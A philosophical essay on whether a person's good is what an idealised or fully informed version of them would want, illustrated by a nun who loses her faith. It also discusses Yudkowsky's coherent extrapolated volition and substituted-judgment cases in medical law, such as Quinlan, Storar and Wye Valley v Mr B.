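The recipe works because the drinker already has a view about drinking petrol. Maria's utilities are harder to fill in:

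| | God called her | There is no God |
|---|---|---|
| She stays | 100 | *x* |
| She leaves | −50 | *y* |

Suppose she is 99 per cent sure that God called her, and gives the other 1 per cent to there being no God. The expected utility of staying exceeds that of leaving by

0.99 × 150 + 0.01 × (*x* − *y*) = 148.5 + 0.01(*x* − *y*).

She therefore stays unless *y* exceeds *x* by more than 14,850. Once she is sure that there is no God, her choice depends only on how *x* and *y* compare, and we can infer almost nothing about which is larger from her thirty years in the convent.

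There may not even be an *x* and a *y* to find. Maria most wants to serve God, and no outcome in the right-hand column includes that. If she wanted nothing else, every outcome in that column would score the same, and the recipe would leave her indifferent between teaching in a school and drinking petrol, which nobody expects of a nun who loses her faith.

Splitting her utilities into parts and dropping the part that concerns God doesn't repair the recipe, because we would still need to know how much keeping her promise would be worth to her without God, which is what we were trying to find out. Suppose the company of the sisters is worth 15 to her, keeping her promise 10, not having to pretend 20, and teaching 10. Staying then scores 25 and leaving scores 30, so she leaves. But if keeping her promise is worth 20, staying scores 35 and she stays.

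Another repair replaces the lost desire with a more general one. Noggle thinks that our most central desires are usually general and can be satisfied in many ways. The Maria we met earlier wanted to comfort people and became a nurse. But she might instead have wanted to belong to something greater than herself, or to obey someone who loved her, and those desires could lead her to a different life. We also have to be careful about what counts as satisfying a general desire. Noggle points out that someone who wants a minor political career could get one by becoming a racist and rising through the Ku Klux Klan. It would be absurd to conclude that this would be good for everyone with modest political ambitions.

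We could also ask the believing Maria what she would want for herself if there were no God. She may already have decided that she would hate to spend her last years on a mistake, which would make *y* larger than *x*. This approach stays closest to the original recipe because it relies on a preference she has now. But she may have no such preference, or only a believer's conviction that nothing would matter without God, which an unbelieving Maria might find quite wrong.

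Finally, we could let her desires change along with her beliefs and predict what she would come to want. We would then have to say how she lost her faith, since different ways of losing it may leave her with different desires. Philosophers who explain a person's good in terms of informed desires have mostly taken this approach, because they expect information to change what people want.

### From information to an adviser

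Full-information accounts hold that what is good for a person depends on what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts. In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson trace the idea to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who considered the view that a man's good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of everything he could do. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly calls the relevant facts to mind. For example, someone who wants to drink from a glass that contains petrol would soon lose that desire if they kept picturing what petrol does to the stomach.

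Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, shows how such accounts grow step by step. We start with the view that whatever I desire is good for me. This fails if I want a drug without knowing its long-term effects, so we require information about the drug. I may be unable to understand the information, so we add that ability. To choose between two films, I need to know how each would affect me, so we add experience of every life open to me. We also require that I choose effective means to my ends. By now the informed person may be very unlike me. If an uneducated labourer's informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems, that self's wish to tackle a hard problem is little evidence of what is good for the labourer.

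David Enoch, who thinks that values do not depend on our desires, asks why anyone who thinks they do should idealise those desires at all. Sobel (2009) reports Enoch's comparison with a watch in *Subjectivism and Idealization*. We put fresh batteries in a watch because we want it to track the time, which does not depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, we would not have this reason to change the batteries. Similarly, if our desires make things good, Enoch sees no reason to improve them first.

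Sobel answers that information gives us a more accurate idea of what we are choosing. To test which ice cream someone likes best, we might have them cleanse their palate between flavours so that they respond to the ice cream and not to toothpaste. We need not assume that one flavour is best whatever they prefer. The reply suits the petrol drinker, who never wanted what was really in the glass. It also explains why Maria should know what teaching is like before she compares it with the convent.

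Appealing to what Maria would want if better informed does not explain why we should imagine her without her faith. A fully informed Maria would lack the belief that God called her only if it were false. If God did call her, full information would confirm her belief. So we have to decide whether there is a God before we can learn what is good for Maria from what she would want as an unbeliever.

### Looking up the film times

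Muehlhauser and Williamson describe someone who wants to go to the cinema and needs to look up when the films start. Looking up the times would be good for her, but if she were fully informed, she would already know them and have no desire to look. So if her good were simply what she would want with full information, looking up the times would not be good for her.

The philosopher Robert Shope called this kind of mistake the "conditional fallacy" in 1978. We commit it when we explain a fact about someone by what would happen under certain conditions, and overlook that those conditions would change the fact we are explaining. The film-goer benefits from looking up the times because she doesn't know them, but under the test's conditions she would already know them. Likewise, it would be good for the drinker to smell his glass before he drank, but a version of him who knew it was petrol would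 have no reason to.

Peter Railton's theory avoids the problem by treating the fully informed version of a person as an adviser, who considers what to want for the actual person given their present situation, including their ignorance. The informed film-goer already knows the times, so she doesn't want to look them up, but she wants her uninformed self to do so. Likewise, the informed drinker wants his uninformed self to smell what is in the glass.

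This solves the problem about film times, but Shemmer asks how the adviser decides what to want for his actual self. He might want a life of leisure for himself but, out of perversity, a life of hard work for his actual self. We could require the adviser to be benevolent, but being benevolent to someone means wanting what is good for them, and "good for them" is what we were trying to define.

Shemmer also asks what the adviser hopes will happen. In his example, the drinker dislikes bitter lemonade but mistakes a glass of it for gin. The adviser wants him to want not to drink it. If he suddenly lost his desire for the drink while still believing it was gin, he would be unable to explain why, and no sensible adviser would normally want that for him. But if the adviser imagines him with all her information, he becomes just like her, and the difference between them that the account depends on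 disappears.

In Shemmer's best version of Railton's account, the adviser may want the actual person to have a desire only if that person could reasonably adopt it on learning that the adviser wants this. A warning about petrol passes this test, since the drinker could check the evidence and already wants to stay alive. Suppose, however, that a man has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, and his adviser has tried vanilla and loves it. She cannot justify her preference by anything he already wants, so on this version vanilla is not part of his good, though most of us would think it might be. Shemmer concludes that the account either fails to give a clear and reasonable answer or departs from what we ordinarily mean by a person's good.

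He also imagines an adviser who has converted to a religion, where the facts permit the conversion but do not require it. The adviser wants the actual person to convert too, but that person has been given no reason to. If the facts leave God's existence open, Maria is in the same position when an informed version of her has lost her faith and wants her to leave the convent.

### Understanding every life

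In 1995, the philosopher Connie Rosati raised two objections to advisers of this kind, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her paper. The first is that the actual person may not care what the adviser wants. Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults without noticing that this hurts them. To understand her situation fully, her adviser has to feel what the friends feel, and will probably want her to be kinder. But if the woman has no such feelings, she may be as unmoved by this advice as someone who hates chocolate would be to hear that an imaginary version of herself craves it.

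Shemmer reports that Rosati herself was unsure how much this showed. A person might reasonably accept the adviser's authority if the adviser's view answers the worries that led them to seek advice. The drinker wanted something pleasant to drink, so he would care about a warning. Maria might listen to an unbeliever's advice if she wondered whether she had imagined her call, but she might see no reason to if she wanted to know how to be a better nun.

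Rosati's other objection is that the adviser could not exist. Choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream is easy because tasting one does not make you a different sort of person. But someone choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of deliberate insensitivity is choosing which sensibilities to develop, and only someone who already has the right sensibilities can appreciate either life from the inside. Rosati argues that an adviser who could appreciate every such life would have no personality of her own from which to prefer one to another. Maria's adviser would have to know what prayer is like for someone sure that God is listening, and also what Sunday morning is like for someone sure that nobody is listening.

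Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that such a person is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. We do sometimes compare outlooks we have held at different times. But if Maria had lost her faith, she would compare her two lives as an unbeliever, and Rosati's adviser is supposed to be free of that kind of bias.

Rosati also argued that full-information accounts cannot handle questions about what kind of person to be, because they identify a person with her current motives, which may conflict with her ideals. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that a person's ideals are part of what motivates her. This answer helps more with a selfish man who already wishes he were kinder than with Maria, whose present ideals are mostly those of a believer.

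David Sobel defends informed desires against Enoch, but in a 1994 paper he raised objections of his own, which Muehlhauser and Williamson summarise. He argued that some lives can only be judged by living them, and that living one can make it impossible to experience another without prejudice. The best remedy he could find was amnesia, where the adviser lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and gets all her memories back at the end.

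Sobel doubted that this would work. Suddenly remembering a life is very different from living it, so an adviser who recovered her memory of thirty devout years, along with memories of many other lives, might no longer be able to judge what those years had been like. The process might also drive her mad. We could stipulate that she stays sane, but perhaps anyone enough like Maria to speak for her would go mad, in which case Maria would have no adviser.

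Sobel's remaining objections do not depend on amnesia. A person's outlook changes with age, so the adviser we get by starting from her at twenty may disagree with the one we get by starting from her at sixty. An adviser used to a nearly perfect life might also see the actual person as we would see ourselves after severe brain damage, and decide that she would be better off dead.

In a comment on Muehlhauser and Williamson's essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, suggests that the last objection comes from how people judge changes. They compare them with what they are used to, and typically feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain. This habit leads people into inconsistent choices, so we have to remove it from the adviser anyway. Once we do, she will no longer see the actual person's life as a terrible loss. Yudkowsky also doubts that living a life always puts someone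 in the best position to judge it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think taking it was an excellent idea, but he does not want an adviser to count that as a reason to give him some.

### Too many versions of the same person

In *Too many cooks*, Horne (2022) argues that even one person at one time has too many advisers. He imagines a woman called Greenie, who wants health, friendship and interesting work, and cares very much about protecting the environment. With full information and perfect reasoning, she might become a marine biologist, a climate scientist or an investment banker who funds green technology. She might also become a terrorist who blows up power stations, finds the work meaningful and is devoted to her comrades. If desires alone decide what is good for her, we cannot exclude the terrorist on the ground that killing people is wrong.

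Perhaps a single ideal Greenie could appreciate all these lives, but then she might find them equally attractive. If not, there are several ideal Greenies, and some of them will be horrified by the others. Either way, the actual Greenie cannot find out what to do just by asking what she would want if better informed.

Horne doesn't think it helps to say that Greenie should listen to the ideal self most like her. It is unclear whether to measure likeness by the number of desires that survive, their strength, or how much else depends on them, and several selves may tie on any of these measures. He also sees no reason to give the most similar self more authority, since we idealised because the actual person was mistaken. In his view, each ideal self is Greenie with better information, and none is more her than the others.

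This argument has less force when we ask what Maria would do. To answer that question, we imagine changing one of her beliefs and as little else as possible, so closeness matters. But when we ask what is good for her, we need a further reason to think that the closest informed Maria knows best.

Horne proposes letting the actual person decide. We should do what our ideal self would want, where that self is the one we would choose to be if we were aware of all the candidates. He compares the chosen self to a trustee, who acts in another person's interests but uses her own judgment. We might object that the actual person is badly informed and often irrational, which was why we wanted advisers. Horne replies that the candidates have already corrected those faults, so any choice among them is reasonable. Greenie may pick the climate scientist because that life is familiar, or she may look at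 the terrorist and find that she has wanted that life all along.

The proposal works only if there is a fact about which self the actual person would choose. This is another counterfactual, and for Maria it may be as doubtful as the first. She would presumably choose an ideal self who still believed in God. But suppose all the informed candidates are unbelievers. If Maria knew this, she would have strong evidence that there is no God, and might lose her faith before she had chosen. We would then be asking an unbeliever to choose on the believer's behalf. Showing her the candidates can change the point of view from which she was supposed to judge them, a problem much like the one with the film times.

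### Correcting less

We can avoid many of these difficulties by requiring the adviser to know less. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to advisers who know everything about every option, and not if "fully informed" means knowing as much as this person is capable of knowing. Rosati herself describes more ordinary good conditions for judgment, in which a person is calm and has the available information.

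Noggle thinks a person's good must fit the convictions and projects that make her who she is, so when we ask what she would want if better informed, we should correct only beliefs and desires less central to her character. He imagines versions of himself who have become a Jesuit monk and a neo-Nazi. He can't identify with either, and he sees no reason to let their wishes determine what is good for him. He adds that there may be no determinate answer to what such a version of him would want, because it is unclear how much of his present self would remain. Answering would be like guessing what he would want after a lobotomy.

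On this view, we can correct Maria's belief that her brother has stopped writing if his letters have gone astray. We should keep her faith, because religious convictions are among Noggle's main examples of what is central to a person. If she asks whether she would do better to give it up, she is no longer asking what would make her life go well for her. Noggle compares the first question to asking which game to play, and the second to asking which move to make in a game.

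Noggle admits that there is no sharp line between the two. Rosati challenged him with the case of a man devoted to the ideas of Ayn Rand, the novelist who praised selfishness. The man very much wants friends but can't keep them. Noggle replies that two of the man's central values conflict, and that he must partly decide who to be, using whichever of his convictions are not in question. Maria could do the same if her faith conflicted with her hatred of pretence.

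His limit has a drawback, though. Suppose that on the night Maria felt called, the voice she heard was another girl's, playing a joke. She has built her life on a mistake about who was speaking, which is as plain a matter of fact as what is in a glass. Under Noggle's rule, it seems we should not correct the mistake, because so much of her character depends on it. This protects the person she has become, but many people would think she had an interest in knowing.

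### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) addresses the practical question of what a very powerful AI should aim at. It begins with a man called Fred, who has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *decision* is for box A but his *volition* is for box B, because he wanted the box with the diamond.

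In this case we assume that we can separate what Fred values from what he believes. Yudkowsky makes this assumption explicit in his comment on Muehlhauser and Williamson's essay. He describes an AI that would model how a person makes decisions, separate the person's final values from their factual beliefs, replace those beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and run the model again. The same method worked for the petrol drinker, and Yudkowsky's example of a man about to drink bleach instead of water is nearly the same case. He accepts that an accurate model of a human would be very messy and that it would be hard to get consistent values out of it.

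Yudkowsky's full proposal involves more than giving people new facts. The AI would act on what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster", were more the people we wished to be, and had grown up further together, where those wishes agreed. His later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, presents this as something to attempt only with an extremely advanced AI, and only if the people attempting it are extremely confident that they can give it a complicated goal.

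One of Yudkowsky's examples of a longer extrapolation is close to Maria's case. Fred hates a man called Steve and has decided to kill him, but he also hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. No such beings exist, as Fred will one day realise. Yudkowsky supposes that Fred's wish to be free of hatred would still grow stronger over the years, and that without the hatred he would be horrified at his old plan. The wish outlasts what it first depended on, like the sailor's love of the sea in Allport's example, though Yudkowsky stipulates that it would.

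He describes the quality of an extrapolation in three respects:

- Spread is how unpredictable the result is. If Fred might or might not want a banana tomorrow, with a 30 per cent chance that he will, his volition is spread.
- Muddle is how far the result contradicts itself. Fred's volition is muddled if he would not want a banana once he had it but would complain if he didn't get one.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person now. At a short distance he would readily agree, at a medium distance he would need long education and argument, and at a long distance he could not understand it at all.

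Suppose an AI simulates Maria's loss of faith a thousand times, varying the details that nobody knows. The spread is small if she leaves in 990 of the runs, and large if she leaves in 560 and stays in 440. Spread is useful for reporting what we can and can't predict about her, but not for explaining why we can't predict it. Yudkowsky counts a result as spread if it depends on chance, on facts we don't know, or on calculations that are too hard to do, so a question with a hidden answer could have the same spread as a question with no answer. He called these measures ad hoc and expected to replace them.

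Yudkowsky thinks that when the result is too spread or muddled, a young AI should leave the problem alone and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess. He would also trust a distant extrapolation more when it warns against something than when it recommends something. If our remote future selves would probably value cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that is a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but a fairly good reason not to destroy all the cheesecakes we have. He is stricter about people helping their friends, and thinks they should not normally go beyond what the friend would readily agree to. By that standard, Maria's brother could tell her about a lost letter, but he could not move her out of the convent on the ground that she would thank him if she stopped believing.

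### A parliament of selves

Muehlhauser and Williamson ask whether Sobel's objections to advisers also count against Yudkowsky's proposal. They note that Railton is trying to say what a person's good *is*, so his account has to give a plausible answer in every case. Yudkowsky is trying to help an AI find out roughly what people value, and a method for doing that can be useful even if it sometimes fails.

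They suggest simulating many versions of a person, extrapolated from different ages and along different paths, and giving some of them seats in a parliament. The members vote on what the actual person should do, and can trade votes on matters they care about less. They adapt the idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who proposed a similar parliament for people unsure which moral theory is right. The parliament combines the versions' conflicting views, and no one has to live several lives in turn, with amnesia between them. But the members might still decide that the actual person is better off dead, and none of them will have lived every life they are voting about.

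The authors also admit that we would have to choose the members carefully, because if most of the possible versions were insane, a random selection would produce a mostly insane parliament. The choice matters even if every member is sane. Suppose that 80 per cent of the Marias extrapolated from the age of nineteen vote for her to leave, but only 30 per cent of those extrapolated from last year do. If each group has half of a hundred seats, the parliament votes 55 to 45 for her to leave. If the younger group has only twenty seats, it votes 60 to 40 for her to stay. Someone must therefore decide how much each period of her life should count before the vote can settle the matter.

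Horne considers a vote among ideal selves too, and thinks some voting rule could probably deal with ties. He objects that the result would mean little to the person supposed to act on it. She could not work it out for herself, and the winning side might have supported the same action for conflicting reasons. One Maria might vote to leave so she could teach, and another because she had come to despise the convent. This is a serious problem if the vote is supposed to give Maria a reason to leave. It matters less to Muehlhauser and Williamson, who want only to inform an AI.

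### Deciding for oneself

Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, doubts that any of these hypothetical people can settle what someone should value. He had been inclined to accept the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, they would have certain attitudes to it after some process of idealisation. His main worry is how to choose the process.

He first imagines a robot whose goal is written in a particular part of its program. We could give the robot as much knowledge as we liked and check that its goal stayed the same, but we would hardly need to idealise, because we could just read the goal. Human beings have no such part. Our beliefs, values and habits of thought are mixed together, and idealisation was supposed to tell us which of these are our values. We therefore can't require it to leave our values unchanged. This is a problem for Yudkowsky's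 assumption, and it is why the simple recipe worked for the drinker and failed for Maria.

Carlsmith then imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirrors, for reasons he can't explain to the actual Joe. He tells the actual Joe that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe may have seen something precious that the actual Joe can't see, or he may have turned into an alien with no authority over him. Carlsmith finds nothing in the idea of full information that settles which is true.

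More ordinary cases raise the same doubt. Suppose a novel contains no false statements but turns most of its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would do the same to her. If idealising her includes having her read the novel, egoism may turn out to be what she really values. We need a reason to leave the novel out, and we can't say that it would mislead her, because on this view there is no truth about her values apart from the result of idealising her. A book that reliably ended people's faith would pose the same problem for Maria.

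We might let the person choose how she is idealised, but her present preferences about this may conflict or be mistaken, and it is unclear why they should overrule her other preferences. Asking which process she would choose once idealised is circular, because we would already need a process for idealising her. Carlsmith compares this to saying that the best way of voting is whichever one would win under the best way of voting. A brainwashed person might also approve of the process that brainwashed her.

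He allows that we may not need a single answer. Different processes may lead to similar results, and even where the results differ, they may overlap a good deal. None of the versions of himself that he takes seriously wants to spend his life eating bricks. Nearly every version of the drinker would want him to put the glass down. The informed Marias might all want someone to look after the older sisters, while disagreeing about whether Maria should do it.

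When better informed versions of ourselves disagree, Carlsmith thinks we have to choose between them. In his view, we can imagine these versions and learn from them, but they have only as much authority as we give them, and we create ourselves partly by deciding whom to listen to. If Maria is wavering, she can imagine herself at seventy as a believer and as an unbeliever, and ask which woman she would rather become. Her brother can't do this for her, because that choice isn't his to make.

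## Deciding as an incapacitated patient would have decided

When patients are unconscious or too confused to understand what their doctors propose, a surrogate, usually a close relative, has to choose for them. Phillips and Wendler's *Clarifying substituted judgement* cites a study in which 47 per cent of hospital patients over 65 needed a surrogate within two days. A surrogate can follow any clear instructions the patient left, but most people leave none. Many courts and ethicists then recommend substituted judgment, which means deciding as the patient would have decided if competent. A competent patient can understand the relevant information, weigh it up and communicate a decision.

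English courts developed the idea in the early nineteenth century to decide how to use an incapacitated person's money. A court could spend the property of a "lunatic", someone who had lost their reason, only for that person's own benefit. In *Ex parte Whitbread* (1815), this rule was an obstacle to helping close relatives in need, even though the owner would clearly have wanted to help them. Judges got round the rule by asking what the owner would have done.

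Broström (2007), in *The Substituted Judgment Standard*, describes this as a legal fiction that allowed reasonable exceptions. Judges sometimes asked what the particular lunatic would have done if sane, and sometimes what "any reasonable lunatic" would have done. The second question required much less evidence, which made abuse easier. Courts later used the same reasoning for people who had never been competent, and extended it from money to organ donation, sterilisation and medical treatment.

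### Quinlan, Fox and Storar

In April 1975, Karen Quinlan, a young woman in New Jersey, stopped breathing for at least two fifteen-minute periods. A respirator kept her alive, but she was unaware of her surroundings and had no prospect of regaining awareness. Her father asked for the power to have the respirator removed. In *In Re Quinlan* (1976), the Supreme Court of New Jersey imagined her "miraculously lucid for an interval" and aware that she would soon return to the same condition. The judges had no doubt that she could then decide to stop the treatment, but this was a claim about her rights, and they did not say that she would decide to do so.

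Quinlan's friends remembered her saying that she would not want doctors to prolong her life in this way. The judges thought these remarks too remote and impersonal to show what she would choose, but they let her guardian and family give their "best judgment" of it, with some safeguards. They added that the overwhelming majority of people would refuse such treatment for themselves. They relied partly on what most people want, much as earlier judges had relied on the reasonable lunatic. After doctors took her off the respirator, Quinlan breathed on her own and lived until 1985.

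Brother Joseph Fox, a member of a Catholic order in New York, discussed the Quinlan case with his community in 1976 and said that he would not want a respirator in her condition. Three years later, when he was 83, his heart stopped during a hernia operation, leaving him in the same condition. Father Philip Eichner, the local director of the order, asked for authority to have the respirator removed. The trial judge asked what Fox would choose if he "became competent for a moment", and concluded that he would want it removed.

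The New York Court of Appeals, in *Eichner v. Dillon* (1981), agreed with the result but did not need substituted judgment to reach it. The court held that Fox had made the decision himself before he lost capacity, so it only had to determine whether there was clear and convincing evidence of what he had decided. It found that there was.

The court ruled on John Storar's case in the same judgment. Storar was 52, had a mental age of about eighteen months, and had lived in a New York state institution since he was five. He had incurable bladder cancer, and doctors expected him to live for three to six months. He was losing blood and needed a transfusion every eight to fifteen days. His mother, who visited him almost daily, asked the doctors to stop the transfusions because he plainly disliked them. The trial judge agreed that Storar would choose to stop them if he could decide and say so, and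 the first appeal court upheld the ruling.

The Court of Appeals reversed it. Storar had never been competent, and the judges thought it unrealistic to ask what he would want if he were. One expert had compared this to asking, "if it snowed all summer would it then be winter?" The judges treated Storar as an infant, whose parent may not refuse lifesaving treatment on his behalf. The transfusions could not cure his cancer, but like food they could keep him from dying of something else first, and they did not cause excessive pain. Both men had died while the appeals were under way.

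### A competent opinion about being incompetent

In 1983, the philosopher Edward Wierenga objected that the trial judge's question about Fox leads to the wrong answer. Nagasawa explains the argument in *Proxy Consent and Counterfactuals*. Fox agreed with Pope Pius XII that doctors may withdraw a respirator only from a patient who is "deeply unconscious" and beyond hope. If Fox were competent, he would be conscious, so by his own principle he would not agree to have the respirator removed.

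Imagining the patient lucid for only a few minutes, as the New Jersey judges imagined Quinlan, does not clearly help. He would know that he was about to lose consciousness again, but he might still beg the doctors to wait in case he stayed lucid. Nothing he had said covered such a strange situation.

Wierenga's objection has the same source as the puzzle about looking up film times. We want the patient's opinion about being unconscious, but we can get it only by imagining that he is not. The repair is also similar to Railton's. Deborah Barnbaum proposed a version in 1999, and Nagasawa revised it so that a surrogate's consent to removing a respirator is valid if and only if:

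1. the surrogate has legal authority to act for the patient; and
2. in the closest world where the patient is able to consent, the patient consents to the removal of the respirator in the *actual* world.

In this version, the conscious Fox considers his actual, unconscious self instead of a conscious man, and agrees that the doctors should remove the respirator. People do not normally consent to events in other possible worlds, so Nagasawa also suggests saying that a competent Fox would believe that, if he were incompetent in the way he actually is, removing the respirator would be best for him.

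The test gives the right answer for Fox, but only because he had already said what he thought about patients in that condition. We could rely on his remarks directly, as the Court of Appeals did, without asking about the closest world. Johansson and Broström (2011), in *Counterfactual reasoning in surrogate decision making*, accept that such a repair may avoid Wierenga's objection, but they think its supporters have not properly understood why a patient's hypothetical choice matters morally.

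### Whether there is an answer about Storar

Nagasawa argues that even the repaired test cannot settle Storar's case. We do not know whether the closest world where Storar is competent has different laws of nature or only different facts. Even if we knew roughly what that world was like, we would have no evidence of how he would choose, because he had never made a reasoned decision. There might also be two equally close worlds, one where Storar agrees to stop the transfusions and one where he refuses to stop them.

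Nagasawa calls the truth-value of the claim "indeterminable", but his reasons support different conclusions. If we merely lack evidence, there may still be an answer that nobody can find, and only a tie would mean that there is no answer. He adds in a footnote that, on Lewis's theory, a tie makes the claim that Storar would consent false rather than indeterminate. As with the trust Maria's aunt set up, the outcome could depend on how the court worded its question.

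The trouble may go beyond missing evidence. On Kripke's view, a competent man with Storar's parents and origin could still have been Storar. But his life would have had to diverge from the actual one by early childhood, and fifty years of school, work and friendships could have given him almost any character. His mother knew that he disliked the transfusions, but that concerned what he wanted as he was. A competent man might dislike them just as much and put up with them for a few more months of walks.

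Nagasawa objects to filling the gap by asking what any competent person, or the average person, would want. He argues that competent people disagreed sharply about the case, and that we have no reason to think a competent Storar would have been average. He also denies that such cases are rare, because babies and small children have never been competent either.

Wrigley (2011), in *The Problem of Counterfactuals in Substituted Judgement Decision-Making*, extends the doubt to patients who were once competent. He argues that we often cannot determine whether claims about what they would have chosen are true. He also thinks we are under strong pressure to interpret many counterfactuals charitably and accept them as true. We do this when we accept one speaker's claim that Caesar, in Korea, would have used the bomb and another's that he would have used catapults. In a hospital, this charity would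 make a surrogate's claim too easy to accept. If a patient's daughter says that he would have refused an operation and his son says that he would have agreed, a charitable doctor could interpret each claim so that it is true, and would still not know whether to operate.

### Competent, but in what state of mind?

In *What the patient would have decided* (2006), Linus Broström, Mats Johansson and Morten Nielsen argue that substituted judgment, as usually stated, gives surrogates little or no guidance. Surrogates have to imagine the patient as competent, but competence comes in degrees, and the standard doesn't specify how competent. It also doesn't specify the imagined patient's beliefs, values, commitments or mood, or the circumstances of the decision. Any of these could change what the patient would decide.

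Broström describes several ways to fill in the missing details. We could imagine patients as they were when they were last competent, or at the height of their powers. We could ask what they would decide given their general personality. Or we could idealise them to some degree, by imagining that they are well informed, have thought the matter through and are not under undue pressure from others.

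Suppose that Maria lost her faith at fifty-nine, fell into a deep gloom, and a month later had a severe stroke. She will die unless doctors feed her through a tube, and she left no instructions. We can stipulate the following answers:

| How we imagine Maria | Her state of mind | Feeding tube? |
|---|---|---|
| As she was when last competent | Gloomy, and sure that nobody is listening to her prayers | Refuses |
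| At the height of her powers | Forty, devout, and sure that her life is not hers to give up | Accepts |
| Deciding as she characteristically does | Anxious not to be a burden on the older sisters | Refuses |
| Under favourable conditions | Calm and well informed about strokes | Accepts if she still believes in God, and otherwise refuses |

Her brother and the prioress could know all these answers and still disagree about what the doctors should do. Idealising Maria does not settle the matter, because we cannot learn from facts about strokes whether the idealised Maria should have her faith back. It is easier to decide for the petrol drinker. If he had swallowed some of the petrol and passed out, he would want treatment on all these readings, unless he was in a very dark mood.

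We could try to choose between the readings by asking what substituted judgment is for. It is usually said to protect the patient's autonomy, the right to make one's own decisions, after the patient can no longer exercise it. Broström and Johansson (2007), in *Is hypothetical consent a substitute for actual consent?*, examine the reasons for letting people make their own choices and find that they do not carry over to choices nobody has made. For example, people enjoy being in control of their lives, but a patient in a permanent vegetative state cannot enjoy anything. Making decisions also helps children learn to run their own lives, but it cannot help someone with advanced dementia learn this. Both benefits come from actually making a choice, which these patients have not done.

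They claim only to have shown that supporters of the usual answer need to give an argument for it, not to have refuted it. Someone could say that we should respect a person's values as well as their decisions. This would exclude readings that ignore Maria's values, but it would not tell us whether to follow those she had at forty or those she had last month.

### Mr B and the angels

In *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B* (2015), an English judge in the Court of Protection had to decide whether doctors could amputate the badly infected foot of a 73-year-old man with diabetes. Mr B had suffered from mental illness since his twenties and had for many years heard the voices of angels and of the Virgin Mary. He would probably die within days without the operation, and one doctor's very rough guess was that he might live for about three years with it. He had opposed amputation for about a year.

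Mr Justice Peter Jackson found that Mr B lacked the capacity to decide. Mr B thought his leg would get better with proper care if he could use it, and he became agitated and ended the conversation whenever anyone tried to discuss his treatment. He had also told a visitor that the Lord did not want him to lose his leg.

In English law, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires decisions to be made in the patient's best interests rather than by substituted judgment. The decision-maker must still consider the beliefs and values that would be likely to influence the patient if he had capacity. *The place of wishes and feelings in best interests decisions* (Series, 2016) explains why the Law Commission, whose proposals led to the Act, rejected a pure form of substituted judgment. The Commission thought that it would often involve much speculation, that a patient's past and present wishes might conflict,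 and that some people had always been notoriously bad judges of certain matters. But it also thought that considering the decision from the patient's point of view was an important mark of respect.

The judge visited Mr B in hospital, talked to him for over an hour and refused to authorise the operation. He thought it no more meaningful to imagine Mr B without his illnesses and unusual beliefs than to speak of "an unmusical Mozart". He wrote that Mr B's religious beliefs were his faith and an intrinsic part of who he was, and should not be called delusions.

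The judge was saying how the law should treat Mr B, not that Mr B could not have existed without those beliefs. Kripke would reject the second claim, since Mozart might have grown up to be a baker with no ear for music. The judge also had good reason not to ask what a healthy Mr B would have chosen. If Mr B had never fallen ill, he might have had a career, a family and someone to visit him in hospital, and he might well have wanted the operation, but we would learn little from that choice about what mattered to the actual Mr B.

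Mr B's belief about his leg is like the drinker's belief about the glass. We can correct it without changing the rest of him, and we have some evidence of what he would then choose, because he told the judge, "Even if I'm going to die, I don't want the operation." His belief in the angels is more like Maria's belief in her call. They had told him that he was going to heaven, so he was not afraid of death, and he said that they had stopped him from thieving.

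If the voices had stopped a week before the hearing, Mr B would still have been fiercely independent, which the judge considered his core quality, and he would still have dreaded a nursing home, because his partner had died in one. So he might still have refused the operation. But he might also have begun to fear death, and we cannot tell whether that fear would have outweighed his reasons for refusing.

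The hospital trust argued that Mr B's religious beliefs should count for very little because they were closely connected with the cause of his incapacity. This would be a serious point if the law required substituted judgment. A surrogate would then have to imagine Mr B as competent, and so perhaps without some of the beliefs that made him who he was. The judge could avoid this problem because he was asking what was best for the actual Mr B, who would have woken up without his foot, believing the doctors had defied the Lord.

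This is a strong reason to follow the wishes of the man with his beliefs, but it does not apply equally to every long-standing delusion. Suppose another man has believed for forty years that his doctors are poisoning him, and has hated living with the fear. The belief has shaped his life as much as Mr B's faith shaped his, but he might be very grateful to anyone who disregarded it. The judge accepted that delusions can sometimes justify giving a patient's wishes less weight. Series notes that the law still largely lets whoever makes the decision choose how much weight to give them. The psychiatrist who gave evidence had favoured operating, by a very fine margin, so another judge might have authorised the amputation.

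### How well relatives predict

Psychologists and doctors have tried to measure how good surrogates are at substituted judgment. They typically ask people who are still competent whether they would want a certain treatment if they had, for example, a stroke that left them unable to speak. They separately ask each person's likely surrogate to predict the answer. David Shalowitz and colleagues combined sixteen such studies in 2006 and found that surrogates predicted correctly 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates the patients had chosen did no better than those the law would have appointed.

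According to Phillips and Wendler, surrogates are only slightly better than a coin toss at predicting what a patient would choose when the scenario involves a large change in the patient's health, which is when doctors are most likely to need them. Surrogates may do even worse at a real bedside, where they are anxious and under pressure.

Some of the studies also make the mistake of scoring uncertainty as a prediction. Johansson and Broström (2008), in *Turning failures into successes*, found that a significant number of them counted surrogates who were unsure as having predicted that the patient would want treatment, on the grounds that doctors normally treat patients unless someone refuses.

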